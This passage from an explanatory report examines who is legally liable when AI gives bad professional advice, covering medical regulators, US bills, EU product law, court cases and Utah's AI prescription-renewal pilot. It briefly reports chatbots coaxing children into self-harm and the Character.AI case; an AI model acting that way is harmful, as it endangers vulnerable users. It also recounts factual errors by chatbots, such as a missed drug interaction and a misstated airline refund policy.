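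The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in Britain, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. National Health Service guidance reserves the final decision for a healthcare professional, as Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) note in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. Yet when a doctor delegates to a human colleague, the GMC holds her responsible only for her decision to delegate and the steps she took to make it safe, while the colleague answers for his own work. An AI cannot answer to the GMC, so when it does the colleague's work, either the doctor is accountable for that work or nobody is.

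The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, does not accept the view in full. Its policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI's risks and prevent harm. If a hospital requires doctors to use an AI and leaves them no way to reduce the risk, the association wants the hospital to be liable. It also wants developers of autonomous diagnostic systems to accept liability when those systems fail. This position is unsurprising, since the association represents people who would otherwise face the lawsuits, but it sensibly distinguishes between a doctor who chose an AI and one whose employer required it.

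### The learned intermediary

American product law has an older version of the same idea. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker generally meets its duty to warn of a medicine's risks by warning the doctor who prescribes it. The doctor knows the patient, so the doctor must decide which warnings matter and pass them on. If the maker warned the doctor properly, a patient who never heard about a risk usually has to sue the doctor instead.

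Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine works differently depending on whether the AI advises the clinician or the patient. If the AI advises the clinician, for example by flagging a dangerous combination of drugs in the medical record, the clinician judges the recommendation before it reaches the patient, so the doctrine may protect the developer much as it protects a drug maker. If the AI advises the patient directly, no clinician reviews the advice first, and the reason for protecting the developer disappears. It is still unsettled which legal theory the patient could then use against the developer.

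They cite a 2024 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could safely take Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, with verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but an ingredient of Paxlovid slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. A doctor who saw that answer first would have had a chance to stop it from reaching the patient, whereas a patient at home would probably have believed it. Current models are much better than the one in that study, but the legal distinction doesn't depend on how often an AI makes this mistake.

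A mixed chat can fall on either side of this distinction. With Google's g-AMIE, a doctor signs off the advice before the patient reads it. Alan's assistant, Mo, advised patients directly, and a doctor reviewed each message up to 15 minutes later. A court would probably care more about whether a doctor had judged the advice before the patient read it than about whether a doctor was in the chat.

Even a professional's presence at that moment may not be enough to protect the developer. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), which Etkin and Joralemon cite, a baby developed polio after a nurse at a Texas public clinic gave her an oral vaccine. No doctor had weighed the risks for her. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure a warning reached the family, because it had reason to know that clinics gave out its vaccine this way. No court seems to have applied this reasoning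 to a chatbot, but a patient's lawyer could argue that a doctor who approves each draft within seconds exercises hardly more individual judgement than that clinic did. If the developer knew that doctors were doing this, it might lose its protection.

Etkin and Joralemon also expect the doctor's own duties to grow. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medicines because of it. If doctors can foresee this, a court may one day decide that a competent doctor would have asked about it. Hospital accreditation rules already require clinicians to ask what medicines and supplements a patient takes. In answering, a patient would mention a pill she takes on a chatbot's advice, but might not mention one she has stopped taking or plans to start. Etkin and Joralemon therefore recommend asking every patient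 directly whether she has consulted a chatbot. In a mixed chat, the doctor can read what the clinic's AI told the patient but not what another AI told her elsewhere, so professionals may eventually have to ask about advice from outside the chat too.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from most lawsuits, which would leave the professional as the main defendant. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office argued that the risk of lawsuits discourages companies from building professional AI tools, even when trained professionals use them responsibly. Professionals would still have to verify an AI's outputs and "stand behind the advice they deliver".

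The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI's errors when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to do three things:

- Publish a model card, which describes the AI's training data, test results, intended uses and limits.
- Publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the AI's behaviour, including any that users don't normally see. It could remove trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, but would have to justify each removal in writing.
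- Give professionals clear documentation of the AI's known limitations and failures, and of the work it suits.

The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. It would lose its immunity for a late update only if the delay caused harm after the deadline. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

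The disclosure rules are the best part of the bill. Holding a doctor responsible for a tool is much fairer if she knows where it fails. But the bill gives patients no new claim to replace the one they would lose. Suppose an AI's summary leaves out a drug, and a competent doctor with no reason to doubt the summary prescribes something dangerous. She was not negligent, and the developer is immune unless it was reckless. Unless the clinic was at fault in some other way, the patient bears the cost of the injury.

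It is also unclear how the bill would apply to mixed chats. It covers an AI only when a professional is using it for a client, so it probably would not protect the developer of an AI that advises someone before a doctor joins. It also defines a professional as someone who exercises independent judgement when using such tools, and a patient could argue that a doctor who approves drafts unread doesn't qualify. But the bill's definition of a developer includes any company that offers an AI under its own brand, so an insurer or a chain of clinics that put its name on someone else's chatbot might claim the same immunity.

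The bill has made no visible progress. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still placed it in the Senate commerce committee in July 2026. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse. Another senator would then have to reintroduce it, because Lummis is not running for another term (AP, *US senator from Wyoming won’t seek reelection in 2026 in Republican stronghold*, 2025). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed the opposite approach in her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

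### The moral crumple zone

Critics object that this view can make professionals answer for systems they barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and run it.

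One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports mostly blamed human error. A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant, but it too concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they "made incorrect decisions because they had incorrect information", while the people who had designed the control room and neglected the valves attracted less attention.

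A doctor whose AI summary leaves out a blood thinner is in a similar position to the operators, but she can usually check the transcript or the record, while they had no better gauge to look at. This makes her easier to blame, provided she had time to look.

A person who is partly at fault can still end up taking other people's share of the blame. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was at fault, but they also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to keep its drivers alert.

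Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to English hospitals. They call the clinician a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. An injured patient will usually find it cheaper and easier to prove that a doctor was careless than to prove that an AI was defective. Vicarious liability then makes the hospital pay, but only if a court first finds the doctor negligent. The doctor doesn't pay the damages herself but has to live with the finding, and Lawton and colleagues note that serious incidents can lead to depression and even suicide among the clinicians involved. Lawton, who runs clinical AI for a hospital trust, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

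### Whether professionals can refuse

Supporters of the view can reply that nobody forces a professional to sign the AI's draft. She can refuse to use the AI, restrict it to intake, or tell the clinic that she needs more time for each case. If she approves the draft anyway, she has accepted the risk.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* describes what could happen if doctors took this view seriously. In its scenario, a hospital tells a doctor that its AI makes mistakes and that she must check its outputs, but also that it can detect things she cannot. She is at fault if she follows a wrong output, and also if she rejects a correct one and the patient suffers. If she bears all the responsibility, she would be justified in refusing to use the AI at all, and patients would lose any benefit from it.

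That dilemma is most serious when an AI finds patterns in a scan that no human can see. Advice in a chat is usually easier to check. Any doctor can find out in a minute whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, so she mainly needs time to check.

A doctor who owns her practice can give herself that minute. But the share of American doctors in practices wholly owned by doctors fell from 60% in 2012 to 42% in 2024, according to the American Medical Association. Most of the others work for hospitals, companies or other organisations that choose the software and set the pace. A salaried doctor can refuse to approve one draft, but she cannot connect the AI to the record or halve the number of cases in her queue.

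Refusing can also mean more work for the doctor. At Alan, a doctor who hid one of Mo's messages had to take over the conversation herself. In Google's simulated consultations, doctors found overseeing g-AMIE mentally demanding, and its long notes slowed their reviews. A clinic makes refusal harder if it plans its staffing on the assumption that reviews are quick.

An employer can have professionals sign decisions they have barely reviewed. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Each refusal had a licensed doctor's name on it, but the doctors signed them in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna replied that the system sped up routine decisions about care that patients had already received.

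British doctors have reason to doubt that poor working conditions would protect them from blame if something went wrong. In 2011 Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in Leicester, was covering for absent colleagues when a computer failure delayed blood results for a six-year-old boy with sepsis. The boy died, and a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter. In 2018 the General Medical Council persuaded a court to strike her off the medical register, but the Court of Appeal reversed this a few months later. She had made serious mistakes and the hospital had failed too, but she and a nurse, Isabel Amaro, were the ones convicted. Amaro also lost her registration.

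Lawyers have more formal support for refusing work. In 2006 the American Bar Association advised public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, to refuse new cases when their workload prevents competent work, and to appeal to someone more senior if their supervisor won't help. A lawyer with too many AI drafts to review could make the same argument. But many public defenders still carry far too many cases, which suggests that a right to refuse helps little when the employer has no money for more staff.

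*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) offers a more moderate version of the view, though it covers English law and diagnostic software rather than chatbots. In Berz's account, the clinician remains the legally accountable decision-maker, but has a duty to use or rely on an AI only if the institution has endorsed it and the clinician has enough information to judge its outputs. This moves part of the burden to the people who design and approve these systems. In a mixed chat, a similar rule could make the doctor answer for what she should have noticed with the time and records she had, and the clinic answer for how much time and how many records it gave her.

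### The doctor in the knee case

Under the strict view, the doctor answers for the ibuprofen. The case against him is strong, because the danger of combining ibuprofen with a blood thinner is well known, the clinic's record listed the blood thinner, and a competent doctor would have checked before approving the draft. He would have to explain himself to the patient and perhaps to his licensing board, and the clinic would probably pay for his negligence if it employed him. The patient would not need to understand how the AI worked. Under the RISE Act, she probably could not sue the developer if it had met the bill's conditions, because the bill counts a "material omission" as an error, and that probably includes a question the AI failed to ask. But disciplining the doctor would not make the AI ask the next patient about her medicines. And if the clinic expected him to approve a draft every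 forty seconds, his replacement could easily make the same mistake.

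## The view that the company running or building the AI should answer

Some people would rather hold a company responsible than the doctor who approved the ibuprofen, because only a company can change the AI, the queue and the gap between the chat and the medical record. If the clinic replaced the doctor, the new one would work under the same conditions. Some would hold the deployer responsible, here the clinic, and others the developer.

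### The case for holding the deployer responsible

The deployer, such as a clinic, makes most of the decisions that determine whether anyone catches a mistake. It picks the AI, chooses which records the AI can read, and sets how many drafts a doctor has to review in an hour. It also profits from those decisions, since a clinic that halves the time for each review can serve nearly twice as many patients with the same doctors. If only the doctors answer for mistakes, the clinic keeps the extra income and bears little of the extra risk. Holding the clinic accountable gives it a reason to check whether doctors have enough time to review each draft.

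The patient also knows who the deployer is, because she chose the clinic and wrote to it, but she may never learn whose model replied. The clinic can usually pay, or has an insurer that can.

American courts already hold hospitals to some duties separate from their doctors' duties. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after a doctor set it in a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the hospital because a jury could reasonably find that its nurses had checked his circulation too seldom and that it should have required a more skilled doctor to examine him. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a hospital must keep its premises and equipment safe, select competent doctors, oversee the people who treat patients, and adopt adequate rules.

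An AI fits that list quite easily. Buying one that nobody has tested on patients who take blood thinners looks like a failure to provide adequate equipment, and setting an impossible review quota looks like a failure to adopt adequate rules. A patient who sues on this basis doesn't have to prove that the doctor was negligent, so the doctor is less likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But under *Thompson* the patient must show that the hospital knew or should have known about the problem. Not every state accepts this kind of claim, and courts may hesitate to apply it to a small clinic.

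### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling against a company that deployed a chatbot is against Air Canada. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day in Ontario, went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver. Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in the family. Its chatbot wrote that a passenger who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the message linked to a page stating that the airline gave no reduction once the trip was over.

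Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. No evidence showed that the employee mentioned applying later. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

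British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, heard the case as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

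Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

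The airline's better argument was that the right answer was one click away. Rivers rejected that too. A customer had no way to know that the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, and the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt's reliance was therefore reasonable. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, in Canadian dollars. (It seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt ten dollars.)

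The ruling is more famous than it is legally important. In a message to fellow legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental development, since courts had already dealt with companies' liability for simpler automated tools. Air Canada also defended itself badly, telling the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it never produced.

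Still, the reasoning about reliance applies well to a mixed chat. If a traveller does not have to check an airline's chatbot against the airline's website, a patient should not have to check her clinic's AI against her medical record. Her trust is even more reasonable if she knows a doctor is in the chat.

A court in Georgia reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case against a developer. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had not believed it. A clinic that warns patients about its AI might try a similar argument, but that argument would be harder to make for a service meant to give people health advice they can use.

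### California's AB 316

In California, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI can no longer argue that the AI caused it autonomously. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*, applies this rule to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" and cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

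Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* notes that the law is also narrow. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) lets defendants argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. So a clinic can still blame the developer for a faulty model, or the doctor for approving a bad draft. The patient still has to prove negligence or some other recognised claim. Because the law covers anyone who used the AI, it probably covers the doctor as well. It doesn't decide which defendant should pay, but it prevents them all from blaming the AI, which has no money to pay the patient.

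### The case for holding the developer responsible

Some faults in an AI are hard for a single clinic to notice. Suppose 200 clinics use the same AI, each has 50 chats a month about painful joints, and a gap in the AI's questions leads to injury for one in every thousand of these patients. A typical clinic would see one injury in 20 months, and would probably blame bad luck or a careless doctor. Across all the clinics there would be ten a month. A developer who heard about them would soon see the pattern, and could correct the fault everywhere with one update. If only clinics and doctors are held accountable, each clinic has to discover the fault for itself, usually after someone is hurt.

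The developer won't hear about the injuries unless clinics report them or share their chats, but liability gives it a reason to ask, and to test the AI before any clinic uses it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When the AI leaves out a question about medicines, that is surely the developer, because writing the question once costs far less than training thousands of doctors to notice that it is missing.

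### Whether advice software is a product

Product liability is the obvious legal basis for a claim against the developer, but the patient has to prove a defect, and a wrong answer isn't automatically a defect.

For a faulty design, many American states require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. This is easy to show if the AI never asks about medicines, since the developer could easily have added a fixed question. It is harder if the AI asks 999 patients and fails to ask the thousandth. The omission then resembles a manufacturing error, where one item differs from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle in a batch, except that the thousandth patient used the same model as everyone else, and the developer built it to give varying answers. A court would probably ask whether some feasible change, such as an automatic check for drug interactions,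 would have made the omission rarer. The patient could also claim that the developer failed to warn clinics against letting the AI suggest drugs without access to the patient's record.

Before product liability can apply, an American court has to accept that the AI is a product. The courts' reluctance over healthcare software is part of this wider problem. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from 1998, defines a product as tangible property. It also includes other things that people distribute and use in much the same way, but excludes services. A patient who types into a clinic's chat receives nothing tangible, and the developer may describe what it sells as a service. McCarty (2026), in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, notes that software as a service has typically faced less liability than products.

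Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable, because strict liability for ideas could discourage people from publishing them. The court accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, since a pilot uses it much like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too. An AI that recommends a painkiller seems closer to the chart than to the encyclopedia. Its output is words, like the encyclopedia's, but a patient uses it as a tool for one practical decision, and nobody publishes it to contribute to public debate.

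In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot that a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product where the mother's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on that distinction. The distinction could help the patient with the sore knee, whose complaint is about a missing step in the intake, but it would help less if an AI asked every question and then gave bad advice.

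### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company installs it on a device or supplies it over the internet. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier. An AI already on the market before then stays under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies it. An update can be a substantial modification, so companies and patients will probably argue about which updates qualify.

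Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and the needs of the people it is meant for. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line under the chat telling patients to consult a doctor would not be enough. But a developer's release of a better model doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

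The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, though the directive makes this easier. If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume a defect. If the case is too technically complex for her to prove, even with that evidence, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without having to explain how the model works. The developer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

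The rules on who must pay bring the two versions of this view together:

- The developer is liable as the manufacturer. So is a clinic that puts its own name on the AI and presents itself as the maker.
- If a defective model made by another company is built into the AI, the patient can generally claim from that company too. Each liable company can owe her the full amount, and they can recover from one another afterwards.
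- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or authorised representative.
- A doctor's careless approval doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her. Her own carelessness can.
- No contract can remove or limit her claim.

A clinic that uses the AI under the developer's name is usually not a manufacturer, and the directive doesn't cover services as such. The patient would have to sue the clinic under national law, normally by proving fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made such claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it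 innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates what companies must do before harm occurs, and an injured patient also needs a way to get compensation.

The directive also leaves some room for the argument used successfully against the mushroom eaters, because information is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer's lawyer is likely to cite this ruling, although an AI is probably different, since the directive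 names AI systems as products and this one is meant to give answers.

Mistakes in legal and tax advice mostly fall outside the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand would therefore have to pay for injuries but not for a customer's lost money. A client who loses her case because a law firm's chatbot missed a deadline would have to rely on contract or negligence law.

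Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria still had no government bill in parliament. A patient generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her country has adopted it.

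The rules will still vary somewhat between countries after adoption. The law firm Covington (2025), whose tracker ran to August 2026, notes that most of the countries it examined let a manufacturer escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but Finland's draft does not. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, although it would hardly excuse a failure to ask about blood thinners.

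### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would take the United States in a similar direction, and would do roughly the opposite of the RISE Act. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would class AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it injures their child.

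PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified the AI or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. A clinic that gave its doctors too little time to review drafts would probably meet neither condition, so the patient would still need to sue it for ordinary negligence. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that state attorneys general could also sue and that the bill would cover harm from before its passage. The law firm expects this retroactive coverage to raise objections about fairness. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

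PolicySoup still lists the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Two more senators, Peter Welch of Vermont and Angus King of Maine, signed on in March 2026. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so someone else would have to lead a new attempt.

### Objections to company liability

Businesses mostly object to the cost. BDI, the main German industry federation, criticises the extension of liability to software in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), and DIHK, which represents the country's chambers of commerce, says in *Product liability extended* that it expects more lawsuits. Both represent companies that would face the claims, but they are probably right that some prices would rise. If one chat in 100,000 led to a payment of $200,000,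 the developer would need $2 from every chat to cover it, plus the cost of lawyers and insurance. A service that charges $29 for a doctor could absorb that more easily than one that offers its AI for free. But each injury costs $200,000 whether or not the developer pays, and without liability the injured patient bears that cost while other users pay slightly less.

Companies might also withdraw useful services. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine helped drive two of its three American makers out of the market. A free medical AI could disappear in the same way even if it helped far more people than it harmed, and people who cannot afford a doctor would lose the most. To keep vaccines on the market, Congress limited lawsuits against the makers in 1986, but it also set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children.

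Developers have a stronger complaint that they cannot see how clients use their models. A company that licenses a general model to hundreds of clinics may not know that one of them has switched off the question about medicines, or expects its doctors to approve a draft every forty seconds. The directive partly accepts this. The maker of a component escapes liability if it proves that the fault came from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's maker. Developers can also set conditions, for example by blocking the AI from suggesting any drug until the clinic has connected its records. A developer that sells to anyone without asking how the model will be used has a weaker excuse for not knowing.

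By contrast, a practice with two doctors and a receptionist can see how its doctors work but cannot test a language model. It would be harsh to make the practice answer for a fault that the developer's own engineers missed, and fairer to make it answer for decisions it understood, such as how many cases to give each doctor.

Finally, professionals may take less care if they know that a company will pay. A doctor with a long queue could easily decide that checking for interactions is now the developer's job. This would be a serious objection if company liability replaced the doctor's duties, but it doesn't have to. Under the directive, the patient can still sue a negligent doctor, and the doctor's licensing board can still discipline him. Most doctors in large organisations don't pay damages themselves, so their licence, their reputation and their wish not to hurt anyone probably influence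 them more than who pays.

### Who answers for the ibuprofen

In the knee case, people who hold the deployer responsible would blame the clinic for keeping the AI out of its records and allowing a forty-second review, even if a court found that the doctor had done his best. People who hold the developer responsible would object that its AI recommended a painkiller without asking what else the patient took, a flaw that testing could have revealed and one update could have fixed for every clinic. In America, the patient would first have to persuade a court that the AI was a product, and the developer would argue that the doctor's approval broke the causal link between its software and her injury. In an EU country that had adopted the directive, that approval would not reduce what the developer owed her. If the clinic had put its own name on the AI, she could claim the full amount from either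 company. The developer might reply that it had told the clinic to connect the record before using the AI for advice about medicines. If it had, the clinic would deserve most of the blame, though the developer could still have made the AI ask what else the patient took.

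## Whether an approved AI may advise alone or only licensed humans may

In the knee case, a doctor approved the ibuprofen, and people disagree over whether he, the clinic or the developer should answer for it. Some people would not require his approval, and think an AI that passes suitable tests should carry out a defined professional task itself, with professionals checking every case at first and only a sample later. Others think only licensed humans should give individualised advice, however well an AI does in tests. Utah is trying out approved AI in medicine, while Illinois has reserved therapy for licensed humans.

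### The case for letting an approved AI work alone

States license professionals to protect people from bad advice, so supporters of approved AI conclude that the quality of the advice should decide who may give it. If an AI renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets as safely as a doctor does, they argue, requiring a doctor to sign each renewal adds cost and delay without protecting anyone. The AI would not need to know the rest of medicine, because it would be approved only for the tasks on which it had passed tests.

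Supporters also point to people who cannot get a doctor. Preliminary figures from OPLR, a Utah state office that reviews licensing rules, show that the number of primary care physicians per head fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024. In its May 2026 memorandum on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also cites research linking 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of that problem to friction in getting a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But his examples of friction include being unable to afford the medicine, which a faster renewal does little to fix.

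The memorandum also compares the AI with current practice. In many practices, a clinician covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests and gives each only limited review. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can supply an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. An AI that asks every patient about side effects may well be more thorough than either. The office concedes, however, that a pharmacist often knows the patient, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's AI handles.

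### The case for licensed humans only

Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, argues that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, because someone has to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, whether a blood test is overdue, and whether a newer medicine interacts with the old one. The American Medical Association objects that Doctronic's AI lacks the full clinical picture, as Dinsmore reports. Both objections are about the AI's competence, so good evidence could in principle answer them.

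Public Citizen also objects that a licensing board cannot discipline software, so if an AI made the decision and no doctor judged the case, the board has nobody to question. No test result could answer this objection, because someone who cares most about accountability could accept that an AI gives better advice than the average doctor and still want a human to give it.

Supporters of approved AI can reply that a state can withdraw a company's permission, which stops the AI for every patient at once and hurts the company far more than one doctor's suspension hurts a clinic. That sanction is serious, but it works only if the state finds out what went wrong, and the state gets most of its information from the company.

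### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

A 2024 law lets Utah's AI office temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. The office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. The text is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite being titled a draft.

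Under the agreement, the licensing division does not treat Doctronic as practising without a licence when its AI authorises a prescription renewal. It treats the AI as meeting the telehealth rules on taking a history before prescribing, provided the AI follows the steps in the company's proposal. Unlike a human telehealth provider, the AI doesn't have to keep medical records and make them available to patients, although the company promised to log every decision for review.

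The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This fits awkwardly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes named professionals as responsible for what the AI does and their licensing standards as "untouched". A doctor who reviews each renewal is more than the named prescriber, so the protection probably matters most once renewals go out unreviewed. A patient could still sue the doctor then, but she would be less accountable to the division, which would not discipline her just for having her name on the AI's decision.

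A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient learns that she is dealing with an AI and that she can complain to the state. She then proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label.
2. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, recent illness, and every other medicine or supplement the patient takes.
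4. The AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It may not change a dose.
5. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, fills it or sends it to a Doctronic doctor with a question. The patient can also ask for a human at any point.

Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine blood tests. It includes ibuprofen and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so the AI's question about other medicines matters a great deal. In its May memorandum, the office proposed stricter rules for blood thinners. Before each refill, the AI would have to ask whether the patient had signs of bleeding, had an operation planned, or had recently started taking aspirin, ibuprofen, or a similar drug. If she answered yes to any of these, the AI would have to send her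 to a doctor. The first refill would last 30 days, and a doctor would see her around day 90 and twice a year after that.

The office decided not to require access to the patient's medical record, because that would exclude people without a regular doctor. It recommended instead that Doctronic ask each patient to share her record or book a free telehealth visit, and note her reason if she declined both. This compromise is reasonable for patients who have no record to share, but weaker for those who have one and skip the request because they are in a hurry.

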